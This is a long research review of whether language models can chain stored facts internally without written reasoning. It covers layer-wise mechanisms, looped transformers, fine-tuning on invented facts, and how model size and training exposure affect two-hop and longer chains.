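Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the gap narrows in larger Llama 3 models. They saw a similar fall in OLMo 2, another model family, from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. These findings need more caution because they did not remove shortcuts, and one of their tasks asks for the capital of the country where a park is located. Their figures also pool four tasks, only two of which involve facts about the world. The other two ask the model to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, and to add 100 to a number and double the result.

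### What it was reasonable to believe at the end of 2024

By then there was good reason to expect larger models to answer more two-hop questions, because they would know more facts and make better use of written reasoning. There was much less reason to expect size alone to greatly improve latent chaining, because the best models still failed more than 90% of the year questions whose facts they knew, and larger models scored only a few points higher than smaller ones.

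Both teams led by Yang suggested that existing designs and training methods might not be enough, but the evidence did not justify concluding that the models had reached a fundamental limit. Ordinary models scored above 80% on country questions, so they could chain some facts very reliably. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found signs of the ability in OLMo 7B, a small model whose entire training data they could search. They identified 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training and never seemed to be guessing. At some point it also answered 13 of the combined questions, although the first item and the answer had never appeared together in its training text. It began to answer 12 of these only after it had learned both single facts.

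The evidence was also too limited for a long-range forecast. The open models that the two teams compared differed in size by at most about tenfold, and neither team tested more than two hops. Comparisons within a model family could not show what new training data or methods would do. The frontier models of 2026 have since completed latent chains of two and three hops.

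## How does a model chain two stored facts internally, and what would more size change?

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. When it chains two facts, it usually seems to retrieve the bridge entity in the earlier layers and the final answer in the later ones. It can store both facts and still fail to chain them, because the later layers may not hold the second one. Extra size should help only if it adds another copy of the second fact in the later layers, or another pass through the layers that already hold it.

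### One question, layer by layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) use the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" as an example. The model keeps a vector for every token and updates it at each layer. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network adds information that its weights associate with the vector. In the early layers, the vector at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. Attention in the middle layers copies this information to the last token, "is". The later layers combine Lennon with "spouse" to produce Yoko Ono.

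Information moves only upwards through the model's layers. If a representation of Lennon first forms at layer 20, and only layers 5 to 15 link him to Ono, the model can't use that link. It could still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because his name is in the prompt and so enters at the first layer.

Biran and colleagues looked for these steps in six models, using 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata. For each model, they removed questions it could still answer without the song or the word "performer". To see what a vector represented, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector represented him. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared. For every wrong answer, the model knew both individual facts.

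| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity appeared before the answer in all six models, although the method found it in only 46% to 75% of the questions they got right. The evidence is weaker that models fail because the bridge entity appears too late. In four of the six models, it appeared later for wrong answers than for correct ones, and in LLaMA 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 of a layer.

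### Giving the model another chance

Back-patching tests more directly whether the model ran out of useful layers. Biran and colleagues ran a question that a model had answered incorrectly and recorded a vector from a later layer. They then reran the question with that vector inserted into an earlier layer at the same token. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

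This way of counting is generous because a model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, which is 496 pairs for 32 layers and 3,160 for 80. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one of 496 attempts would succeed on 39% of questions. We also can't conclude much from the higher success rate of LLaMA 3 70B (about 57%, against 39% to 47% for the 8B model), since the larger model had six times as many attempts.

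Luck probably doesn't explain all the successes, because they were not spread evenly. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, most came from moving a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the account predicts. Still, the figures show how many failures some patch can repair, which may be well above the number that occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* explains how a model's later layers can lack a fact stored in earlier ones. Its experiments used an eight-layer transformer trained on 40,000 facts about invented entities and on two-hop questions that combined some of them. When the model processed a single fact, the earlier layers found the answer by about layer 5, so the later layers only had to turn it into output and never learned to look up the fact themselves.

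The model therefore did well on new two-hop questions if their second fact had served as a second hop elsewhere in training, but accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own. Training the later layers further on these single facts, supplied as internal vectors, improved accuracy substantially without any new two-hop examples. This is stronger evidence than back-patching provides that the later layers lack the second fact, though it comes from a small model with artificial data.

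### Does the bridge entity really come first?

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models work through the hops in order. They applied the same vector-reading method to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with up to four hops that the models had answered correctly. If the lookups happen in order, the first bridge entity should appear at the subject ("Imagine" in our example) in an earlier layer than the final answer does at the last token. The table shows how often the bridge entity did not appear in an earlier layer in Llama 3 8B, among questions where the method found both entities.

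| Hops | Questions | Final answer appeared earlier | Final answer appeared earlier or at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. Liu and colleagues also write that they saw no inversion in these questions, but this is true only of the averages. With four hops, the averages were 5.6 and 4.2, so the order reversed, although in GPT-J the first bridge entity still came before the answer on average.

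They propose that the early layers recall many facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in the deeper layers then picks one out. The words "spouse" and "Imagine" might suggest Yoko Ono before the model has identified Lennon. Leaving aside a term for other routes, their account can be written as

P(right answer) ≈ P(ordered route) × P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct recall) × P(direct recall succeeds)

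Direct recall of this kind is hard to distinguish from a shortcut, and Liu and colleagues did not rule out shortcuts by requiring a model to know all the single facts. Early layers can also produce common names by accident, and one such match is enough to make an answer seem to appear early. After strict filtering to take out these matches, the four-hop order in Llama 3 was still reversed, but in one version by less than 0.2 of a layer.

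The intervention experiments suggest that models differ in how much they use each route. Disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens hurt GPT-J's performance more than disturbing them at the subject, while the opposite was true for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, seems to have relied more on the route through the subject. The two models are similar in size, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of scale.

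The two accounts can both be partly right, but they imply different patterns of improvement. If a larger model improves mainly by recalling answers directly, its scores should rise on well-known chains but not on questions designed to exclude shortcuts. If it gets better at retrieving the two facts in order, its scores should rise on both.

### The cost of storing a fact twice

A model that uses different layers for each hop may need two copies of a fact, one low in the stack for when the fact comes first in a chain and one higher up for when it comes second. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much information models need to store. Suppose there are N people, each with R relations to others, such as a mother or a boss. Naming one person out of N takes log₂N bits, so the possible methods need

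one copy of each fact, used for both hops: N × R × log₂N bits

two copies of each fact: 2 × N × R × log₂N bits

every two-hop answer memorised separately: N × R² × log₂N bits

With 10,000 people and 17 relations, these come to about 2.3, 4.5 and 38 million bits. Earlier research found that a transformer can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the three methods need about 1.1, 2.3 and 19 million parameters.

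Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented people and measured how well they had learned the answers. When the researchers assumed that the models stored two copies of each fact, the estimated information came close to 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off once the models had learned nearly everything. This assumption fitted the results better than either of the other methods. When the models wrote out the intermediate person, the results fitted the assumption of a single copy of each fact.

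The models' behaviour on new questions was also consistent with their storing two copies of the facts. Without chain of thought, they could answer a new combination of facts only if each fact had already appeared in the same position in another two-hop question. With chain of thought, they could always handle facts that had never served as a second hop, but results on other kinds of new question varied from run to run.

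But the capacity evidence is less precise than it looks. The same kind of model stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter when tested on single facts. If that is the true limit, the two-hop results would be consistent with roughly 1.6 copies of each fact, as though the models had duplicated only some of them.

Probing did not confirm the idea either. Johnston and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the intermediate person from the models' internal vectors. This person was no easier to identify in the models that seemed to combine facts than in those that seemed to have memorised every answer. Linear classifiers can miss information that is present, so the result doesn't refute the two-copy account, but the evidence for that account is still indirect and comes from very small models.

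### More parameters at the same depth

Widening a model without adding layers gives it room for second copies of facts, but doesn't cause it to learn those copies. If the two-copy account is right, a wider model trained on the same text should get better at chaining facts that the text uses in both positions, until all the copies fit. It should improve little at chaining facts that appear only in isolation.

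Width might also help by leaving more layers for the second fact. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained ordinary models of a fixed size on facts about 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people. Half of the information that could eventually be read from a model became readable 65% of the way up the stack with 20,000 people, 83% with 50,000 and 92% with 100,000. Models with more facts to store retrieved them later, so a wider model with the same facts should find the bridge entity earlier and have more layers left. But developers often train larger models on more text, which could cancel this benefit.

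Some evidence suggests that extra parameters don't replace suitable training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of GPT-2, the largest with about 770 million parameters, on invented facts and questions. Every size needed at least five times as many training questions for three hops as for two, and twenty times as many for four. The larger versions also had more layers but still needed the extra questions.

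### More layers

If each lookup takes a few layers, a deeper model should manage longer chains. Yao and colleagues found this in small models, which they gave enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

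Each added layer also added parameters, so depth may not account for all of the improvement. Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of layers L that k hops require in the worst case, provided that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on the starting entity:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the numerical precision in bits, d is the width of the model and H is the number of attention heads per layer. With 16-bit precision and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (d = 768 and H = 12), the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would not require even a second layer until the chain had more than a million hops. It shows that depth must eventually grow with the length of the chain if everything else stays fixed, but it is not useful for chains of two or three hops.

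Large pretrained models don't seem to use extra layers for extra hops. Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity first appeared 28% of the way through the layers of LLaMA 3 8B and 34% of the way through those of the 70B model, which means the larger model took three times as many layers to get there. This would help explain why the second hop did not become more common in larger LLaMA-2 models.

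Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar pattern when they trained linear maps between the internal vectors of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. Layers at the same relative height matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads much the same computation over more layers. They also found no sign that Llama models relied on later layers for questions with more hops. However, they tested only 20 questions for each number of hops and measured each layer's effect on later tokens, so they could have missed a lookup that affected only the token the model was about to write. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites another study that found no systematic difference in relative depth use between model sizes, though its tests covered mathematics and general language understanding, not chains of stored facts.

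A fair test would compare models that have the same parameter count and training text but differ in depth and width. If the number of layers limits chaining, the deeper models should complete longer latent chains and find the bridge entity at a smaller fraction of their depth. If the deeper models only spread the same steps over more layers, they should do neither.

### Using the same layers again

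A looped transformer needs only one copy of each fact, because the layers that retrieve Lennon on one pass can retrieve his wife on the next. At an equal parameter count, looping should therefore improve chaining of isolated facts much more than recall of single facts, and more passes should allow longer chains.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with a block of four layers. When the block was run at least twice, it learned to combine facts it had never combined in training. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes, found the bridge entity but scored zero on questions that required this, however long it trained. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, sharing weights between the lower and upper four layers raised accuracy from near chance to between 54% and 97%, including 62% to 79% on natural-language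 questions based on Wikidata.

Massoli and colleagues examined Kohli's models and found that the bridge entities appeared in the order of the chain. One model reached 80% accuracy on 6-hop chains after four passes and on 12-hop chains after six. When they replaced the part of a vector that represented a bridge entity, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. When the replacement represented the same entity but came from a different chain, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of the cases tested. These looped models seem to chain the facts one after another.

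Looping does not always work, though. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that plain looped models still fail to combine single facts, but that a version that also passes word-like vectors from one loop to the next succeeds. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that ordinary, looped and DiscoLoop models all answered almost no held-out two-hop questions when trained to predict every token, as real language models are. Two of the three variants of their own design solved the task almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When the design was trained to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model still remembered both facts.

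Kohli and colleagues also trained their models only on the answer, which may be why plain looping worked for them. So the prediction holds in some small experiments but fails in the one whose training is closest to ordinary pretraining.

Evidence from larger looped models is encouraging but indirect. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model using four passes roughly matched the non-looped Qwen3-4B on most benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 41% with one pass to 67% with four, then fell to 64% with eight. But the model was trained with four passes, which put it at a disadvantage when it used only one, and the benchmarks do not separately measure performance on latent two-hop questions. If GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers, as reports suggest, then on this account it should improve more at chaining facts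 than at recalling them.

### More tokens before the answer

When the model writes "John Lennon" before the answer, the bridge entity re-enters at the first layer, so the model can recall the second fact from the same copy it uses for single questions. With accurate written steps, even a fairly shallow model should answer most two-fact questions when it knows both facts. If models often wrote the correct bridge entity and then failed on a second fact they could recall alone, missing copies in the later layers could not be the main problem.

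Filler, such as a repeated phrase, is different because it doesn't contain the bridge entity. Layer 5 at a later token can't use a vector computed at layer 20, so the number of layers still limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. Filler might help a model recall more candidates in parallel or find the bridge entity sooner. It should not help when the only copy of the second fact is stored below the layer where the bridge entity appears. If filler let a model reliably combine facts it had learned only in isolation, the layer-by-layer account would need revising.

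## Can models combine facts they have just been taught, and does size or data decide it?

Models can sometimes combine a newly taught fact with one they already know. When both facts are new and come from separate texts, models almost always fail unless they write out the steps. In these experiments, training data mattered much more than model size, although researchers have tried only a narrow range of sizes.

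### Two invented facts

To rule out shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues taught models facts about people who don't exist. Each of their 693 chains links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without a chain of thought, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, in separate documents. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, the total came to 68,580 pairs. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data, then asked them the two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

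All four models knew the single facts and answered the two-hop questions well with chain of thought, but scored 0% without it. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also checked whether the right city had become even slightly more likely. They compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions, and the two were nearly identical throughout training.

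GPT-4o is probably far larger than Llama 3 8B, yet it failed just as completely. This is weak evidence about size, because with chain of thought, GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o mini. Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service worked less well on the larger model.

They then tried two ways of helping Llama 3 8B. The first was to control which layers stored which facts, since a model can't use a second fact stored below the layer where the bridge entity appears. They trained layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. This training also made the model worse at the single facts, which makes the result harder to interpret. But the original 0% is already evidence against layer order alone being the problem. If the facts were scattered evenly across the layers, about half of the chains would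 have them in the right order by luck, and the model should have answered those questions correctly.

The other intervention rewarded the model for representing the spouse in its tenth layer when it read the two-hop question. Llama learned to do this for the chains in its training questions, but not for new ones, and its accuracy did not improve.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model represents Hay differently when it is about to write the name than when it has just read it. Learning whom Russ married trains the model to produce Hay as an answer, while learning where Hay was born trains it to start from Hay as an input, and nothing in the training connects the two representations. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model reads the name it has just written. Wang and Sun gave much the same explanation for why models fail to reverse facts.

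### One invented fact and one familiar one

Llama 3 8B did not fail in every setting. It answered some two-hop questions correctly when the two facts appeared in the same training document. It also answered some without fine-tuning, when the facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts from ten unrelated chains.

The result for shared documents is hard to interpret. If one document mentions Russ, Hay and Showing, training makes Showing directly predictable from Russ, so the model can skip Hay. When Balesni and colleagues put facts from three other chains in the same document, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other chains, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss remained slightly better than chance. A model that had only learned which names and cities appeared together would pick the right city 25% of the time from four options and 9% of the time from eleven, so scores above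 zero don't prove that the model chained the facts.

A further experiment, by Balesni and colleagues, gives much better evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts that ended in something real, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked it who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned about Scala's creator in pretraining, and no text could have linked him to an invented person. They made 17 such datasets of about 20 facts each, and asked 63 types of question.

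Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, or roughly 31% of those for which it knew both facts (0.20 / 0.65). Its loss was also much lower on the right answers than on shuffled ones, and guessing common answers would not produce this gap. Success varied a lot between types of entity.

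This clearly shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can chain two facts it learned separately. The result is strange because the model learned the new fact through the same kind of fine-tuning that had produced 0% before. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of training passes and the paraphrases did not explain the difference, and they had no other explanation. They ran this experiment on only one model, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would do better.

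Balesni and colleagues made only one broad comparison of model sizes, and it used real facts. They gave 19 models two-hop questions from the set that Biran and colleagues built, sampling 1,500 questions for each model and scoring it only on those whose individual facts it could recall. The models included Llama 3.1 from 8B to 405B, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, and several generations of Claude. All did better with chain of thought, and without it many scored zero on most types of question. The gap appeared to narrow in larger models, but Balesni and colleagues don't put much weight on this, since larger models may have memorised more of the combined answers. They conclude that "it remains unclear how this ability scales with model size".

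### Has the model seen these facts combined before?

One possible explanation is that the pretraining data already included text combining facts about Scala with other facts, but no such text about Hay. Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of such text by controlling all of their models' training data.

The experiments in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* used GPT-2 models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend, an enemy and six other details, such as a birthday and an employer. For one group, the pretraining text also combined facts about two people, for instance by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The held-out group appeared only in ordinary biographies. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group, so the combined facts in the pretraining text never involved anyone held out.

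The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the exposed group and tested them on the rest of that group and on the held-out people. The table shows two-hop accuracy for several versions of the pretraining text.

| Combined facts in pretraining | Exposed people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
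| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Structured records that don't name the friend | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

Naming the friend did not help by itself, probably because a model that reads the friend's name can predict the birthday from it without working out who the friend is. When the name is left out, the model has to get from the person to the friend's birthday internally.

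None of the nine versions helped with held-out people. In the version that scored 76% on the exposed group, the model still recalled 82% of the single facts about held-out people. If it had chained those facts with any reliability, it would have scored far above 1%.

The high scores for exposed people are weak evidence that models can combine facts, because if the pretraining text has already given the birthday of Zinedine's friend, a model can answer the question by recalling that statement. The paper concludes that the extra text creates associations for particular people, not a general method of combining facts. Exposure to two-hop text also did not help with three-hop questions, on which every version scored 1% or 2%.

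Model size made no difference to scores on the held-out group. GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on two-hop questions about these people, even though they knew 93% or 94% of the single facts. A small model built like Llama 3 showed the same pattern.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives a more precise account of which exposure matters, because its test questions were combinations that the model had never read. As noted earlier, its model could use a second fact in a new two-hop question only if that fact had served as a second hop in training. The first fact needed no such practice:

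| First fact practised in two-hop questions | Second fact practised in two-hop questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The improvements came in stages. The model first memorised the practice questions, and only much later began to answer new ones.

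The researchers also tested how the model represented the bridge entity by taking the internal vector for an entity from one fact and putting it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model answered correctly with the substituted vector, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. The model seems to have developed a common representation of each entity, which the second hop could use regardless of which fact had led to the entity.

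This pattern fits Balesni and colleagues' results quite well. In the chains that no model could combine, the second fact had never served as a second hop. In the Scala questions, only the first fact was new, and text about a programme written in Scala or a company that uses it may well have gone on to mention Scala's creator. Nobody has searched Llama's pretraining data to check. The pattern isn't universal, since Johnston and colleagues' models needed practice with both facts in the right positions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* mainly tested models of one size, with eight layers, so it can't show whether a larger model would need less practice.

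### How does training store the new fact?

Even when the second fact is familiar, a model may fail to combine the two because of how it learned the first. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models on false facts about real people and things. For example, a model might learn that someone is now a citizen of Japan and then have to name the head of state of that person's country.

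Shi used 213 questions of this type, in which the new fact comes first and a fact the model may already know comes second. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state 97% to 100% of the new facts, and they knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. The table shows how often they answered the combined questions correctly without chain of thought, and how often the unaltered models could combine the original, true facts.

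| Model | Original facts | New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | New fact, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

Shi's method leaves the text of the new fact alone and adds a term to the training loss. Let h be the model's internal vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. Let e be the vector that the original model had in the same layer after reading "This is about Japan". The added term is

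read loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

It is zero when the phrase produces the same vector as the word "Japan". Another term keeps the vectors for other people's countries unchanged, so that the model doesn't start treating everyone as Japanese.

In Qwen2.5-7B, this distance was typically 0.70 before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.79, so the model had learned to output "Japan", but its representation of the person's country was no closer to Japan than before. Shi's method reduced the distance to 0.16. Shi also inserted the right vector by hand into models that had been given ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions then rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55% in Qwen2.5-7B, with smaller gains in the other two models. This supports Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that models store the bridge entity as something to output, in a form the second hop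 can't use.

Changing the training text helped much less. CaKE, a rival method that adds practice questions written by another language model, scored between 27% and 34% on the same questions.

Shi presents the results as showing that models can combine newly learned facts more often than facts they had already learned. The scores are higher for the new facts, but the new chains go through different entities from the original ones, and their second facts may be easier. The method also trains the model on phrases much like those in the test questions, which gives it direct practice at the first hop. It also relies on bridge entities that the model has already learned well. The model has no established vector for Hay, who appears only in the fine-tuning data, so the method doesn't directly solve the problem of combining two invented facts.

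Ordinary fine-tuning did much better when the new fact came second, with models answering 81% to 89% of the combined questions correctly. But Shi taught each altered fact, or small set of facts, to a separate copy of the model, and a copy that repeated whatever it had just learned would get most of these questions right.

All three models in the main comparison have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi found that the benefit persisted in a 14-billion-parameter model, which suggests that doubling a model's size doesn't eliminate the problem.

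### How much practice do longer chains need?

Yao and colleagues measured how much practice a model needs to combine facts, using the smallest GPT-2, trained from scratch. Their larger dataset had 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as instructor or adviser. They trained the model on every individual fact and a varying number of questions that combined facts, then had it answer new combined questions directly.

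| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 40,000 | | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | | | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | | | 100% |

(The empty cells are amounts that Yao and colleagues did not test, mostly because the dataset doesn't contain that many different questions.)

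Accuracy rises abruptly as the number of training questions grows. The model had learned almost nothing useful from 100,000 three-hop questions but had nearly mastered the task with 200,000. Anyone who stopped at 100,000 would have concluded that it couldn't learn three-hop reasoning.

Each extra hop multiplied the practice needed by about ten. If n is the number of training questions and k the number of hops, the results on this dataset roughly follow

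n ≈ 20,000 × 10^(k − 2)

By this formula, five hops would take about 20 million questions, though nobody has tested that. On a smaller dataset with 10 relations, the number of questions needed grew more slowly, about fivefold for the third hop and fourfold for the fourth.

Each extra hop requires many more practice questions because the number of possible questions grows even faster. With 20 relations and 100 possible starting people, there are 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions. The model needed to practise on about a quarter of the three-hop questions but only an eighth of the four-hop ones. Yao and colleagues confirmed that the main difficulty was the number of combinations, not following four facts in a row, by fixing the relations used for the first and second hops of every four-hop question. This left 40,000 possible questions, and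 practising on 20,000 of them was enough.

The model needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, instead of 2 million, when it learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop ones, then four-hop ones. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped only modestly. Probing suggested that the early stages of training built the lookups for the first hops and that later stages added to them.

The larger GPT-2 models also needed the extra questions, as did a GPT-2 that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Natural text is very unlikely to contain a quarter of all possible three-hop combinations for any set of facts. Frontier models that can follow such chains have presumably learned a more general method, or had practice that these small models lacked.

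### Is there a best size for implicit reasoning?

A larger model could even do worse if its extra capacity let it memorise its training text instead of learning the underlying pattern. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found something like this in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, but only under particular conditions.

They trained Llama-style models of many sizes from scratch on knowledge graphs, and tested whether the models could fill in missing facts. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. Each test question had ten possible answers. Unlike an ordinary two-hop question, each one named only the final relation ("grandfather"), so the model had to work out from other examples which chain of facts that relation stands for.

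One graph, FB15K-237, contains 310,116 real facts about 14,505 entities. Larger models fitted these facts better. But after long training, the loss on the missing facts fell as models got larger and then rose again. The largest models had overfitted, learning the training facts in a way that carried over badly to new ones.

Larger models could match the best result if the researchers stopped training early enough, so this does not mean that models reason worse beyond a certain size. Wang and colleagues use "optimal size" to mean the size of the smallest model that gets the best achievable loss on a given graph. A larger model's extra parameters are unnecessary for that graph, and they do harm only if training goes on too long. In most of the experiments on artificial graphs, training lasted 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each. On a graph the size of FB15K-237, that would be about 33 passes over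 every fact.

The optimal size depended on how complicated the graph was. Wang and colleagues measured this with what they call graph search entropy:

H = N × (log₂λ + R)

N is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked to each other, and it reflects how many ways a path through the graph can continue. R is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which relation the next step will use. A graph with 1,000 entities, λ = 8 and R = 2 has an entropy of 1,000 × (log₂ 8 + 2) = 5,000 bits.

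Across the artificial graphs, the optimal size grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of entities in the example would therefore raise the optimal size by about 620,000 parameters. The fitted line explained 85% of the variation and predicted the optimal size for FB15K-237 quite closely.

Models can store about 2 bits of plain facts per parameter, 250 times the figure for reasoning. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as memory. But they suggest that a model may have plenty of room for the facts and too little for the inferences. In this study, larger models reasoned better up to an optimal size, which depended on the data and rose with more facts and more types of relation. Frontier models learn from text that is far more complicated than these graphs, so the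 study gives no reason to think that they have passed their optimal size.

Wang and colleagues found the law using artificial data. They replaced names with random numbers because the trends were noisier when they wrote the facts as sentences. They point out that a model could need fewer parameters if the names were meaningful.

### A contrast with facts in the prompt

Everything so far concerns facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* instead puts all the facts in the prompt. It covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. The models had no instruction tuning or special training in reasoning.

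The prompt gives the birth years of three people. It then pairs each of three more people with someone from the first group who was born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

At 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, every model scored within 5 points of the 33% expected by chance, even though the prompt is only about 100 tokens long. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, while other designs of the same size stayed near chance. If a model follows the link between facts on a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, then s + (1 − s)/3 = 0.50, so s is 25%. Most of the transformers' advantage disappeared when the researchers spread 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements. All the models could retrieve single facts, scoring at least 99% when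 the prompt stated five birth years and asked for one of them.

The model can read every fact it needs, so this failure can't come from missing knowledge or from facts stored in the wrong layers. The paper attributes it to the training data, which contained few examples of this kind of reasoning, and recommends adding such examples early in pretraining. Size may have some effect, since only the largest transformers scored above chance. But Llama 3 8B, which has about as many parameters as those models and had far more training, could answer some of Balesni and colleagues' two-hop questions from a prompt with ten distracting chains. More recent frontier models do much better still.

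### Size, exposure or wording?

Accuracy depends most on whether the model has seen the facts used in combinations during training. With model size fixed, practising the second fact in other combinations raised accuracy on new questions from near chance to perfect, while a sixfold increase in parameters did not improve accuracy for people whose facts the model had never seen combined. Wording has the next largest effect, but only for people whose facts the model had seen combined. Leaving out the friend's name raised accuracy for them from 2% to 54%. Shi's method shows that changing how training stores a fact can also more than double accuracy, without any change to the text.

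However, these experiments tested the effect of size less thoroughly than the effect of practice. Researchers varied practice from nothing to millions of examples, but most of the models they trained from scratch had fewer than a billion parameters. Many scores were also close to zero, where a modest benefit from size would be hard to see. Yao and colleagues' results show that accuracy can rise suddenly once a model has had enough practice examples. There may be a similar threshold for size that these models were too small to reach.

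The effects of size and training data are also hard to separate in commercial models. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which combines more facts in more ways. If a new model chains facts better than its predecessor, the improvement may come as much from its training data as from its parameter count.

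## How many steps can frontier models take without writing them down?

In January 2026, the best model in Greenblatt's tests could chain two facts more than half the time, and three facts about a third of the time, without writing anything down first. By September, GPT-6 Astra could take four or five steps on some questions. Both results far exceed those of the 2024 models, but they come from narrow sets of questions and don't fully separate better chaining from better recall.

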